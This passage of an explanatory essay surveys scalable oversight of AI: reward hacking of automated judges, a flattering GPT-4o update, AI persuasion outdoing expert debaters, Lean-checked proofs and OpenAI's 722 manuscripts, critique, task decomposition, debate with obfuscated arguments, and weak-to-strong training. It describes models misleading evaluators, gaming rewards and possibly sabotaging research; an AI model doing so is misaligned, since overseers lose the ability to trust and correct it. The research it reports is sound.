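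The re-analysis is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The original researchers told them that the limit on the reward model's information was intentional, because real evaluators also see only part of what they need. Chandna and colleagues reply that the published paper doesn't mention this. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much difference that made.

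They also accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. There is decent evidence, then, that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but the effects Wen and colleagues measured are probably larger than a competent developer would get.

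Neither version of the experiment tests the case that alignment researchers fear most. In the original, the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it. In the corrected version, both had what they needed to do so. A superhuman system would be able to find the right answer, but its evaluator would not be able to recognise it, so a correct answer would not reliably earn more approval than one that only sounded correct.

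### How bad does the judge have to be?

Experiments with automated judges give a rough idea of how a judge's errors affect training, because researchers can vary an automated judge's accuracy in a way they cannot with people. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* studies training in which a program accepts or rejects each output. When half of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start, training raised the acceptance rate but lowered the share of correct outputs. When only a tenth were wrong at the start, both rose for as long as the researchers measured them. Training can therefore still work well with an imperfect judge if its mistakes are rare enough.

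A better judge helps but does not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, or a strong judge, which agreed 92% of the time. Even with the strong judge, the panel rejected 15–21% of the points newly credited to the model during medical training and 19–28% in science. These shares did not grow during training.

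In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when an evaluator, also a language model, judged its solutions correct. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write formulaic answers that the evaluator accepted whether or not they were right. The researchers prevented this by including the true answer for 1% of the training questions.

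This is encouraging for triage, because hospitals learn the true answer for many patients within days. A provider could mix these cases into the training instead of relying on nurses' approval alone. It is less encouraging for questions such as whether a proposed medical research programme will prove worthwhile in twenty years, where true answers may be hard to get for even 1% of cases. All three experiments also used programs or models as judges, and people might be harder to fool in some ways and easier in others.

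### AI systems that out-argue experts

An overseer often hears the system's argument before she decides. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of current models with that of skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

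The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI beat them by another 4.6 points. None of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. The AI also outperformed professional canvassers, by 5.9 points.

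In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

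These results do not show that an AI system can talk a trained nurse into a wrong decision. The participants were members of the public discussing policy questions, which often have no correct answer, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

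An oversight decision takes effect at once, so it matters little whether the overseer would change her mind months later. Participants also couldn't tell true claims from false ones, which is more worrying for oversight. A nurse who reads a 300-word justification for "not urgent" may have time to check only two of the reasons. The experiments also suggest limiting how much a system may write to justify its answers, as a simple precaution.

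### Is checking easier than doing?

Many people reply that an overseer doesn't have to be as good as the system, because checking work is usually easier than doing it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes trial and error, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, can't be solved quickly.

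People can sometimes oversee work they could not have done themselves, provided it comes with something to check. If a triage system marks a patient urgent because of an abnormal heart tracing, a nurse who could not have spotted the abnormality herself might still recognise it when the system points it out. A "not urgent" mark is harder to check. It means that nothing about the patient requires immediate care, and no single finding can prove that. The nurse has to look for everything that might be wrong, which is more or less the original task.

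The same difference appears in other work, such as software testing, where one failed test shows that a program has a bug but many passed tests don't show that it has none, as the students who checked the tangled programs found. Checking is easiest when the system can give a complete proof that its answer is right, which is regularly possible only in mathematics and some parts of computing.

### How a computer checks a proof

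Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. A fairly small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, earlier theorems or earlier steps according to fixed rules. This check doesn't require insight into why the proof works or trust in whoever wrote it, so it also works on proofs from a system that no mathematician understands.

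The competence gap between humans and AI hardly matters for proofs that a program can check. A person who trusts the program can know that a theorem is true even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read. This is the best evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee superhuman work.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose can be hard to check. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In August 2026, the company released ten further results with formal proofs in Lean. The accompanying document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that its model had generated the mathematical arguments, but took responsibility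 for the correctness of the manuscripts.

### What happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model produced them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems. Some contained claimed solutions to questions that had been open for decades. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

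OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a plus or minus sign wrong, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the problems to an internal audit, as OpenAI does, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

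These 17 manuscripts are a little over 2% of the release, but that figure is almost useless for estimating the true error rate because experts had hardly begun to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how far to trust the rest.

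Experts are finding the other manuscripts slow to check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory, and that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible and, as a journal editor, would have rejected it.

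Some proofs also rest on others that nobody has confirmed. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looks for new mathematical methods in 38 of the 372 families and lists several headline proofs that it did not independently check. One family depends on an unverified manuscript from another family. If the earlier manuscript is wrong, the later one may fail too, as the two that relied on the sign error did.

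*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of a separate set of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after the proofs were revised. The paper also describes an AI-assisted proof by a mathematician named Tang. Three reviews by other AI systems found no errors in it, but OSVerify then found one that broke the argument. These are case studies, so they don't show how often OSVerify itself misses errors.

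The release supports the view that checking can be easier than doing, but mainly for the results with a formal proof. For the others, a model can now produce a manuscript using about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, while a specialist may need weeks or months to be sure it is correct.

### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement someone wrote in Lean. A person still has to check that this statement means what mathematicians intended, and small details can change its meaning. For example, subtracting natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) in Lean never gives a negative result, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may therefore be easy to prove but have little to do with the original question.

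Mistakes of this kind are common even when careful people do the work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed each translation by hand. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In another seven cases, the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections for mistranslation by October 2026.

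Checking a theorem's statement is far less work than checking its proof, since the statement may take ten lines and the proof ten thousand. But the checker has to understand the question, and for a very advanced result, only a few people may be able to tell whether a formal definition captures the right idea.

Experts also make mistakes when they write the questions and answers used to test AI systems. Some of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written by mathematicians, turned out to contain errors. A system that gave the right answer to a faulty problem could have lost marks for it, much as a triage system loses marks for spotting an emergency that the physicians missed.

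Lean cannot check whether a result is important or new, or whether the manuscript credits earlier work. *What the Machine Invented* found that some adaptations of existing methods needed to acknowledge their sources more clearly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the August results.

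Outside mathematics, it is much harder to state formally what a system is meant to do. For example, a provider could prove that its triage software marks every patient with a recorded pulse above 130 as urgent, but not that it marks every patient who needs a doctor immediately as urgent, because nobody can define that group precisely in terms of the data the front desk enters.

### More output than anyone can read

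Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

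Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews are public. The amount of code had grown, while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. It would be surprising if reviewers had kept up with several times as much code without changing how they worked, though fewer comments don't prove that they understand less. The code may have become cleaner, or people may discuss it elsewhere.

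Extra reviewers or a slower pace would help when there is too much code to review, but not when no available reviewer understands it. In practice, the two problems are hard to separate, because people who stop reading the code gradually lose their grasp of how the system works and can no longer judge code they would once have understood.

Companies are also tempted to let AI do the reviewing. In the checks on OpenAI's preprints, a tool found errors that people had missed, which suggests that this can work well. A question for scalable oversight is whether the people in charge can rely on such a tool when they can't check it themselves.

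### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people work because organisations adopted them slowly. They also doubt that AI will leave people far behind at many real-world tasks. A computer can calculate further than a person in chess, but they argue that skilled people predicting an election may already be close to the limit of what anyone could know in advance.

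Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to compare a machine with an unaided human, because people also use tools, including AI. They made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results nearly contradict the second prediction. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that tests with so little at stake reveal little about dangerous persuasion. However, self-interest doesn't protect an overseer much. For example, a nurse who lets a system talk her into accepting a wrong mark usually loses nothing herself and may save ten minutes.

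The mathematical results pose a different problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If most of the proofs hold, a model has solved problems that specialists had worked on for years. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that pure mathematics resembles chess, because the solver has all the necessary information from the start and progress doesn't depend on events in the world. That answer seems fair, and it fits the evidence from triage, where models did much better with a completed record than when they had to follow a conversation.

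Even if their doubts about general superintelligence are right, direct oversight can fail as soon as a triage system is better than the nurse on duty at the cases she is meant to check. This may happen early for a newly qualified nurse working alone at night. Slow adoption would give hospitals time to prepare, but the amount of AI-written code at the leading AI companies suggests that adoption is not slow everywhere.

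Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every output either. They favour controls such as audits, monitoring that alerts people when a system behaves unexpectedly, and limits on the system's access. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Alignment researchers would accept most of these measures, but the two sides disagree about whether such controls will be enough for systems whose work nobody can judge, or whether people will first need AI help to understand what they are controlling.

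## How can AI help a person judge work they cannot check alone?

Scalable oversight researchers want to use AI to turn questions people cannot answer into ones they can. In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. In task decomposition, people and models split a hard question into parts that a person can judge. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. In each case, a person makes the final judgement. During training, this assisted judgement would replace the unaided approval that RLHF relies on. Once a system is in use, the person's judgement could decide, for example, what happens to a patient.

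### Critique

Suppose the triage system marks a woman with back pain not urgent. A second model, the critic, generates the objection that a blood pressure of 88 over 50 does not fit a strained back. The nurse can then take the blood pressure again and consider whether the objection is sound, instead of having to think of everything that could be wrong with the patient.

The procedure has four steps:

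1. A model answers a question.
2. A critic, which may be a copy of the same model, reads the question and the answer and describes specific flaws.
3. The person checks each criticism and accepts or rejects it.
4. The person judges the answer in the light of the criticisms that held up.

Using an AI critic to help a person judge work assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this assumption on summaries of stories and articles in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Evaluators found about 50% more flaws with the critic's help. When other people had written summaries to mislead, evaluators with help also found the planted flaw 50% more often. However, the evaluators could read the original text, so the critic mostly made up for limited time and attention, and did not supply knowledge they lacked.

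Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect a flawed answer with how well they could name the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the gap between detecting flaws and naming them did not clearly narrow. The researchers concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into words. A nurse who sees no objection to a mark could therefore feel reassured even though the critic had, in some sense, the information to object.

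*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI study, used harder material. OpenAI paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. It then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write criticisms that human raters preferred. Knowing where the bugs were helped the raters judge the criticisms. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to the human ones in 63% of cases.

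The reviewers sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, so this experiment included some real gaps in knowledge. It also showed that critics invent flaws, which is the most obvious weakness of critique. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and passed on fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments but less often added them. They mainly filtered CriticGPT's objections and found few of the bugs it had missed.

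Filtering becomes harder as the system being checked improves. Suppose the triage system is right 99% of the time, and a critic objects to 80% of its wrong marks and 10% of its right ones. Among 1,000 patients, the critic raises 8 justified objections and 99 unjustified ones. The nurse then has to pick out the one good objection in every 13 or so. If they all sound equally convincing, she may do more harm by listening to the critic than by ignoring it.

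If the person cannot judge the criticisms either, a model could criticise those too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 32 professional annotators in China. On school mathematics questions, annotators were right 66.3% of the time when they answered alone, 82.5% when they reviewed two other people's answers, and 90.6% when they also saw two reviews of those answers. Part of the gain came from using more people, since a majority vote among five independent answers, which took about as much work as the last arrangement, was right 81.8% of the time.

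The same annotators then reviewed a model's work on harder mathematics questions. Alone, they were right 43.8% of the time, while the model was right 63.3% of the time. They reached 68.8% after reading two of the model's answers, and 70.3% after also reading two of its critiques. This is encouraging because they were clearly worse than the model on their own but outperformed it with its help. With a further layer of critiques, however, their accuracy dropped to 65.6%. The drop amounts to only a few questions and may be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that adding layers will eventually make any problem easy.

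### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

An AI helper can show a person the evidence it found, its reasoning, its verdict, or all of these. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared nine kinds of help. Raters, who could search the web, checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker scored 87.7% and the average rater scored 75.1%. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, and on those people did better than the AI.

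Without help, individual raters were right about 69% of the time on these sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help produced a significant gain. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was as high as 86% if the AI was right, but significantly lower than that of unaided raters if it was wrong. With evidence alone, they improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

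The best overall result came from using the AI's verdict where the AI was confident and a majority vote of people with access to the evidence for the rest. This reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

The benefit of the evidence did not last. In a later round, the raters had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. A hospital that introduced such an AI helper would have to keep testing whether it still helped. Jain and colleagues also chose a task in which people could look things up and understand what they found, so their results are a better guide to helping overseers who lack time than those who could not understand the work.

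### Splitting a hard question into parts

A person may be unable to judge the answer to a big question, such as whether a hospital should close two of its four emergency departments, even with a list of the answer's flaws. Task decomposition breaks such a question into smaller ones. Researchers proposed two main versions of it in 2018.

Iterated amplification, the proposal of Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, applies decomposition to the answer:

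1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to produce such combined answers directly.
5. The improved model helps with the next round, in which the person can take on harder questions.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which applies decomposition to the evaluation. Developers first train helper models on tasks that people can judge, such as estimating ambulance times or summarising studies of hospital closures. A person then uses these helpers to judge harder work, such as the whole closure plan. That judgement helps train a more capable model, which may then help people judge still harder work.

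*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes both proposals as splitting hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. The person decides how to split the question, whether the parts look right, and how much weight each deserves. This is a little like managing a team of specialists and can go wrong in similar ways.

Small chances of error add up. If a conclusion needs ten answers to be right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all ten are right about 60% of the time. At 99% each, the figure is about 90%. The person may also leave out the most important question, and then the conclusion can be wrong even if every answer is correct.

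Some judgements may not split well into smaller questions. An experienced nurse can often see that a patient is seriously ill before she can explain why, and separate questions about pulse, temperature and pain might miss what she noticed. Defenders of decomposition can reply that her impression must depend on something about the patient, which a long enough series of questions could capture. But that might take thousands of questions, and nobody knows how often important judgements are like this.

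There is little evidence from human judges. The closest experiment is the second of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they all saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

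The lists did not help. People with them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without them. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI answer also scored 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so a better model might split the problems better. The experiment also used only one round of splitting, without the repeated training that both proposals depend on.

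The participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who verifies them may come to trust the conclusion too.

### How debate works

With decomposition, a person has to go through all the parts or trust a model with them. Debate tries to find the one part on which the answer turns. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following procedure:

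1. Two copies of a model receive a question and defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. In training, one model's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If so, the best way to win is to be honest, and the person can rely on the winner even if she cannot answer the question herself.

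For example, suppose a model uses 1,000 lines of arithmetic to calculate how many nursing hours an emergency department will need next year. A second model disputes the total, but the judge has time to check only one line.

The second model selects line 500, and the first model gives its running total there. The two models' totals match, so the mistake must come later. At line 750 their totals differ, so the mistake must lie between lines 501 and 750. Each check halves the disputed part, from 1,000 lines to 500, then 250, until a single line is left after about ten checks. The models' figures for that line have the same inputs but different results. The first model's line multiplies 48 by 7 and gives 366. The judge works out that the answer is 336, and the second model wins.

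The judge did not have to understand the rest of the calculation. A calculation of a million lines would have required only about ten more questions. If the total had been right, the second model would have had to dispute a correct figure somewhere, and the same procedure would have led the judge to a correct line.

This works because every line has a definite right value, both models can calculate it, and the judge can check the line at the end. It also relies on the models answering the questions they are asked. In less formal debates, a model might evade a challenge by changing what it meant by a word. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them.

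### What the theory shows

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with problems in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. A judge who can only make quick checks can settle questions in NP if one model proposes a solution. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE contains many problems outside NP, though nobody has proved it.

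A board game illustrates why a second debater helps so much. Suppose a judge must decide whether the first player can force a win within 100 moves. One model could show the judge a sequence of winning moves, but that would prove little because the opponent might have played better. A full answer would have to cover every possible reply, which is far too much to read. In a debate, one model plays for the first player and the other plays against it. If both play perfectly, the judge only has to see who won.

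"If both play perfectly" is a very strong condition. It means that the honest model always finds the best move, and the theory also treats the judge as a program that makes no mistakes in the final check. Real models and tired people don't meet these standards. The result shows what debate could achieve in principle, but Irving and colleagues said that whether it works in practice depends partly on facts about humans.

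The original theory also allowed the honest model an unrealistic amount of computing. The number of steps it needed could double with each added yes-or-no choice, so a problem with 100 such choices could require about 10³⁰ steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side can always win with a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more.

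The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels of an image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing models chose the pixels. However, the models could only reveal actual pixels, so they could not make false claims as they could in a debate using arguments.

### Flaws that neither side can find

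The most serious theoretical objection concerns obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that nobody can locate. Suppose a model presents 1,000 plausible steps to show that a new drug is safe. Its opponent has good evidence that the drug is dangerous, and therefore that at least one step is false, but cannot work out which one.

The halving procedure now fails. When the judge asks which half contains the mistake, the honest model can only guess. If one step in 1,000 is false, picking a step at random finds it 0.1% of the time. Failing to find a flaw doesn't prove that the argument is sound, because a flawed argument would look the same. If the judge accepts every long argument that survives, dishonest models can win with obfuscated ones, but if she rejects them all, honest models lose even when their arguments are correct. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the model that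 wrote the argument may not be able to locate the flaw.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a response. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to identify which one is false. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

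This removes the advantage a prover gains from making an argument whose flaw even it can't locate. In the drug example, the estimator can assign each of the 1,000 steps a high probability and still conclude that they are unlikely to all be true. To win, the prover would have to point to a step where the estimate is off, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know where the flaw is. The honest side therefore needs only about as much computing power as its opponent.

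The guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. It therefore does not cover a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true. A model defending a true claim has to find a sturdier argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may have no such argument.

### Debates about a text the judge hasn't read

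To test debate on people, researchers need questions with known answers and judges who know less than the debaters. Most early experiments created this gap by letting only the debaters read a short story, often science fiction. The judge had to answer a multiple-choice question about it.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not improve the accuracy of judges who could not see the full text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is right half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

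Khan and colleagues confirmed this with language models as debaters in 2024, and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues report the opposite pattern for consultancy, where stronger consultants persuaded judges more often whichever side they argued, so the judges' accuracy fell. This is some of the best evidence for having two sides, since it suggests that an opponent can make persuasive skill help judges instead of misleading them.

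A judge who cannot see the text lacks information, but can understand the relevant paragraph as well as anyone once a debater quotes it. These results should therefore apply fairly well to a doctor who has no time to read a 300-page patient record. They are weaker evidence about front desk staff judging a debate between two models about a heart tracing, because the staff could study the tracing for an hour and still not know which model was right.

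Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a somewhat more realistic gap in knowledge between models and judges. They asked 68 people, half chosen for mainstream views and half for sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The models could cite reference sources, while the judges started with only their own beliefs. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In consultancy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

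Debate had a 15 percentage point advantage over consultancy for people with mainstream views, but only a 5 point advantage for the sceptics, which was not statistically significant. Debate helped people with mainstream views mostly by making them less likely to be talked out of a correct answer, which happened in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions.

### Debates beyond the judge's knowledge

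Other experiments have used questions on which the judges really lacked expertise. An early one, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, had encouraging results without using debate. People who chatted with a language model about difficult multiple-choice questions did better than either they or the model did alone.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a less hopeful explanation for the gains on questions that tested factual knowledge. People who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer these questions correctly. Those who did well may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only while people can answer questions the model gets wrong, and models have learned a great deal since 2022. This explanation does not account for the gains on questions about reading passages.

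In their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban that few of the 192 participants could answer. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time before they talked to it and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer, in effect a one-turn debate. This half scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly.

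The two arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. In those cases, participants who had read both sides were more accurate than those who had not. This comparison was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating. In 72 conversations, someone reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

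Jain and colleagues also tested a one-turn debate as one of their nine kinds of help, with one AI report arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. The debate neither misled raters when the AI was wrong nor helped them when the AI was right. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored it.

The largest study so far also has the most favourable results among those in which judges had real gaps in knowledge, rather than gaps created by hiding a text from them. In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. For example, judges had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three short turns.

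The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore improved people's judgement on topics they didn't know, as its supporters had hoped. But there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve.

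Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of judges and gave more weight to confident members. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. A hospital could act on confident judgements and send the others to someone more senior.

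### Is debate better than trusting the model?

In most of these experiments, researchers compared debate with a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time. This is an easy baseline to beat, because someone who always trusted the consultant would score 50%. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a triage system that unreliable, so it would want to know whether debate beats simply accepting the answer that a good model prefers.

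As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had done this with human judges and a modern frontier model. The 2026 experiment is not such a test either, because its consultant also argued for an assigned side. Its results suggest that such a test would be hard to pass. Before seeing any debate, five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of the same kind of questions correctly. The human judges would have scored far higher by asking one of these models than they did after listening to a debate.

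A supporter of debate can fairly reply that accepting a model's answer works only if the model is honest, and debate is meant for situations in which nobody can assume that. A better test would use a model that is right 95% of the time and misleads people the other 5%, and would measure how often judges catch the misleading answers and how often they wrongly reject correct ones.

A good result in such a test would be only part of the case for relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI research agent that might sabotage its work. The agent must have become good at debating, this skill must make it mostly honest, and it must stay honest to that degree while in use. The experiments with human judges mainly tested the link between winning and honesty, mostly using models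 that had not been trained to win debates.

The developer must also use the agent where some errors are tolerable. An AI company can often repeat a research experiment that gave a false result. An emergency department that sends home a patient with a heart attack may not get a chance to correct the mistake, so it would need a much more reliable judge or another safeguard to catch errors the debate misses.

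## Can a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

Debate, critique and task decomposition all leave the final judgement to a person. This is impractical when a system makes thousands of decisions an hour, and these methods don't help if the person cannot follow the question even with assistance. Researchers have therefore also studied less direct forms of supervision. People might give a strong model imperfect training labels and hope it learns to do better than the labels, or let a weaker AI system that they trust do the judging. In most of these experiments, a small language model stands in for the human overseer.

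### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Suppose nurses label several thousand difficult triage cases as urgent or not urgent, but only 60% of the labels are right. A provider then trains a large model on these labels. If the model learns to copy the nurses exactly, it will also be right 60% of the time. But it may have learned a lot about illness from its earlier training, and the nurses' labels may be enough to get it to use that knowledge to identify urgent cases. It could then be right more often than the nurses.

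In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues named this effect and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. They trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. To find out how well the large model could do with perfect supervision, they also trained it on correct answers.

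Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result with weak labels − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

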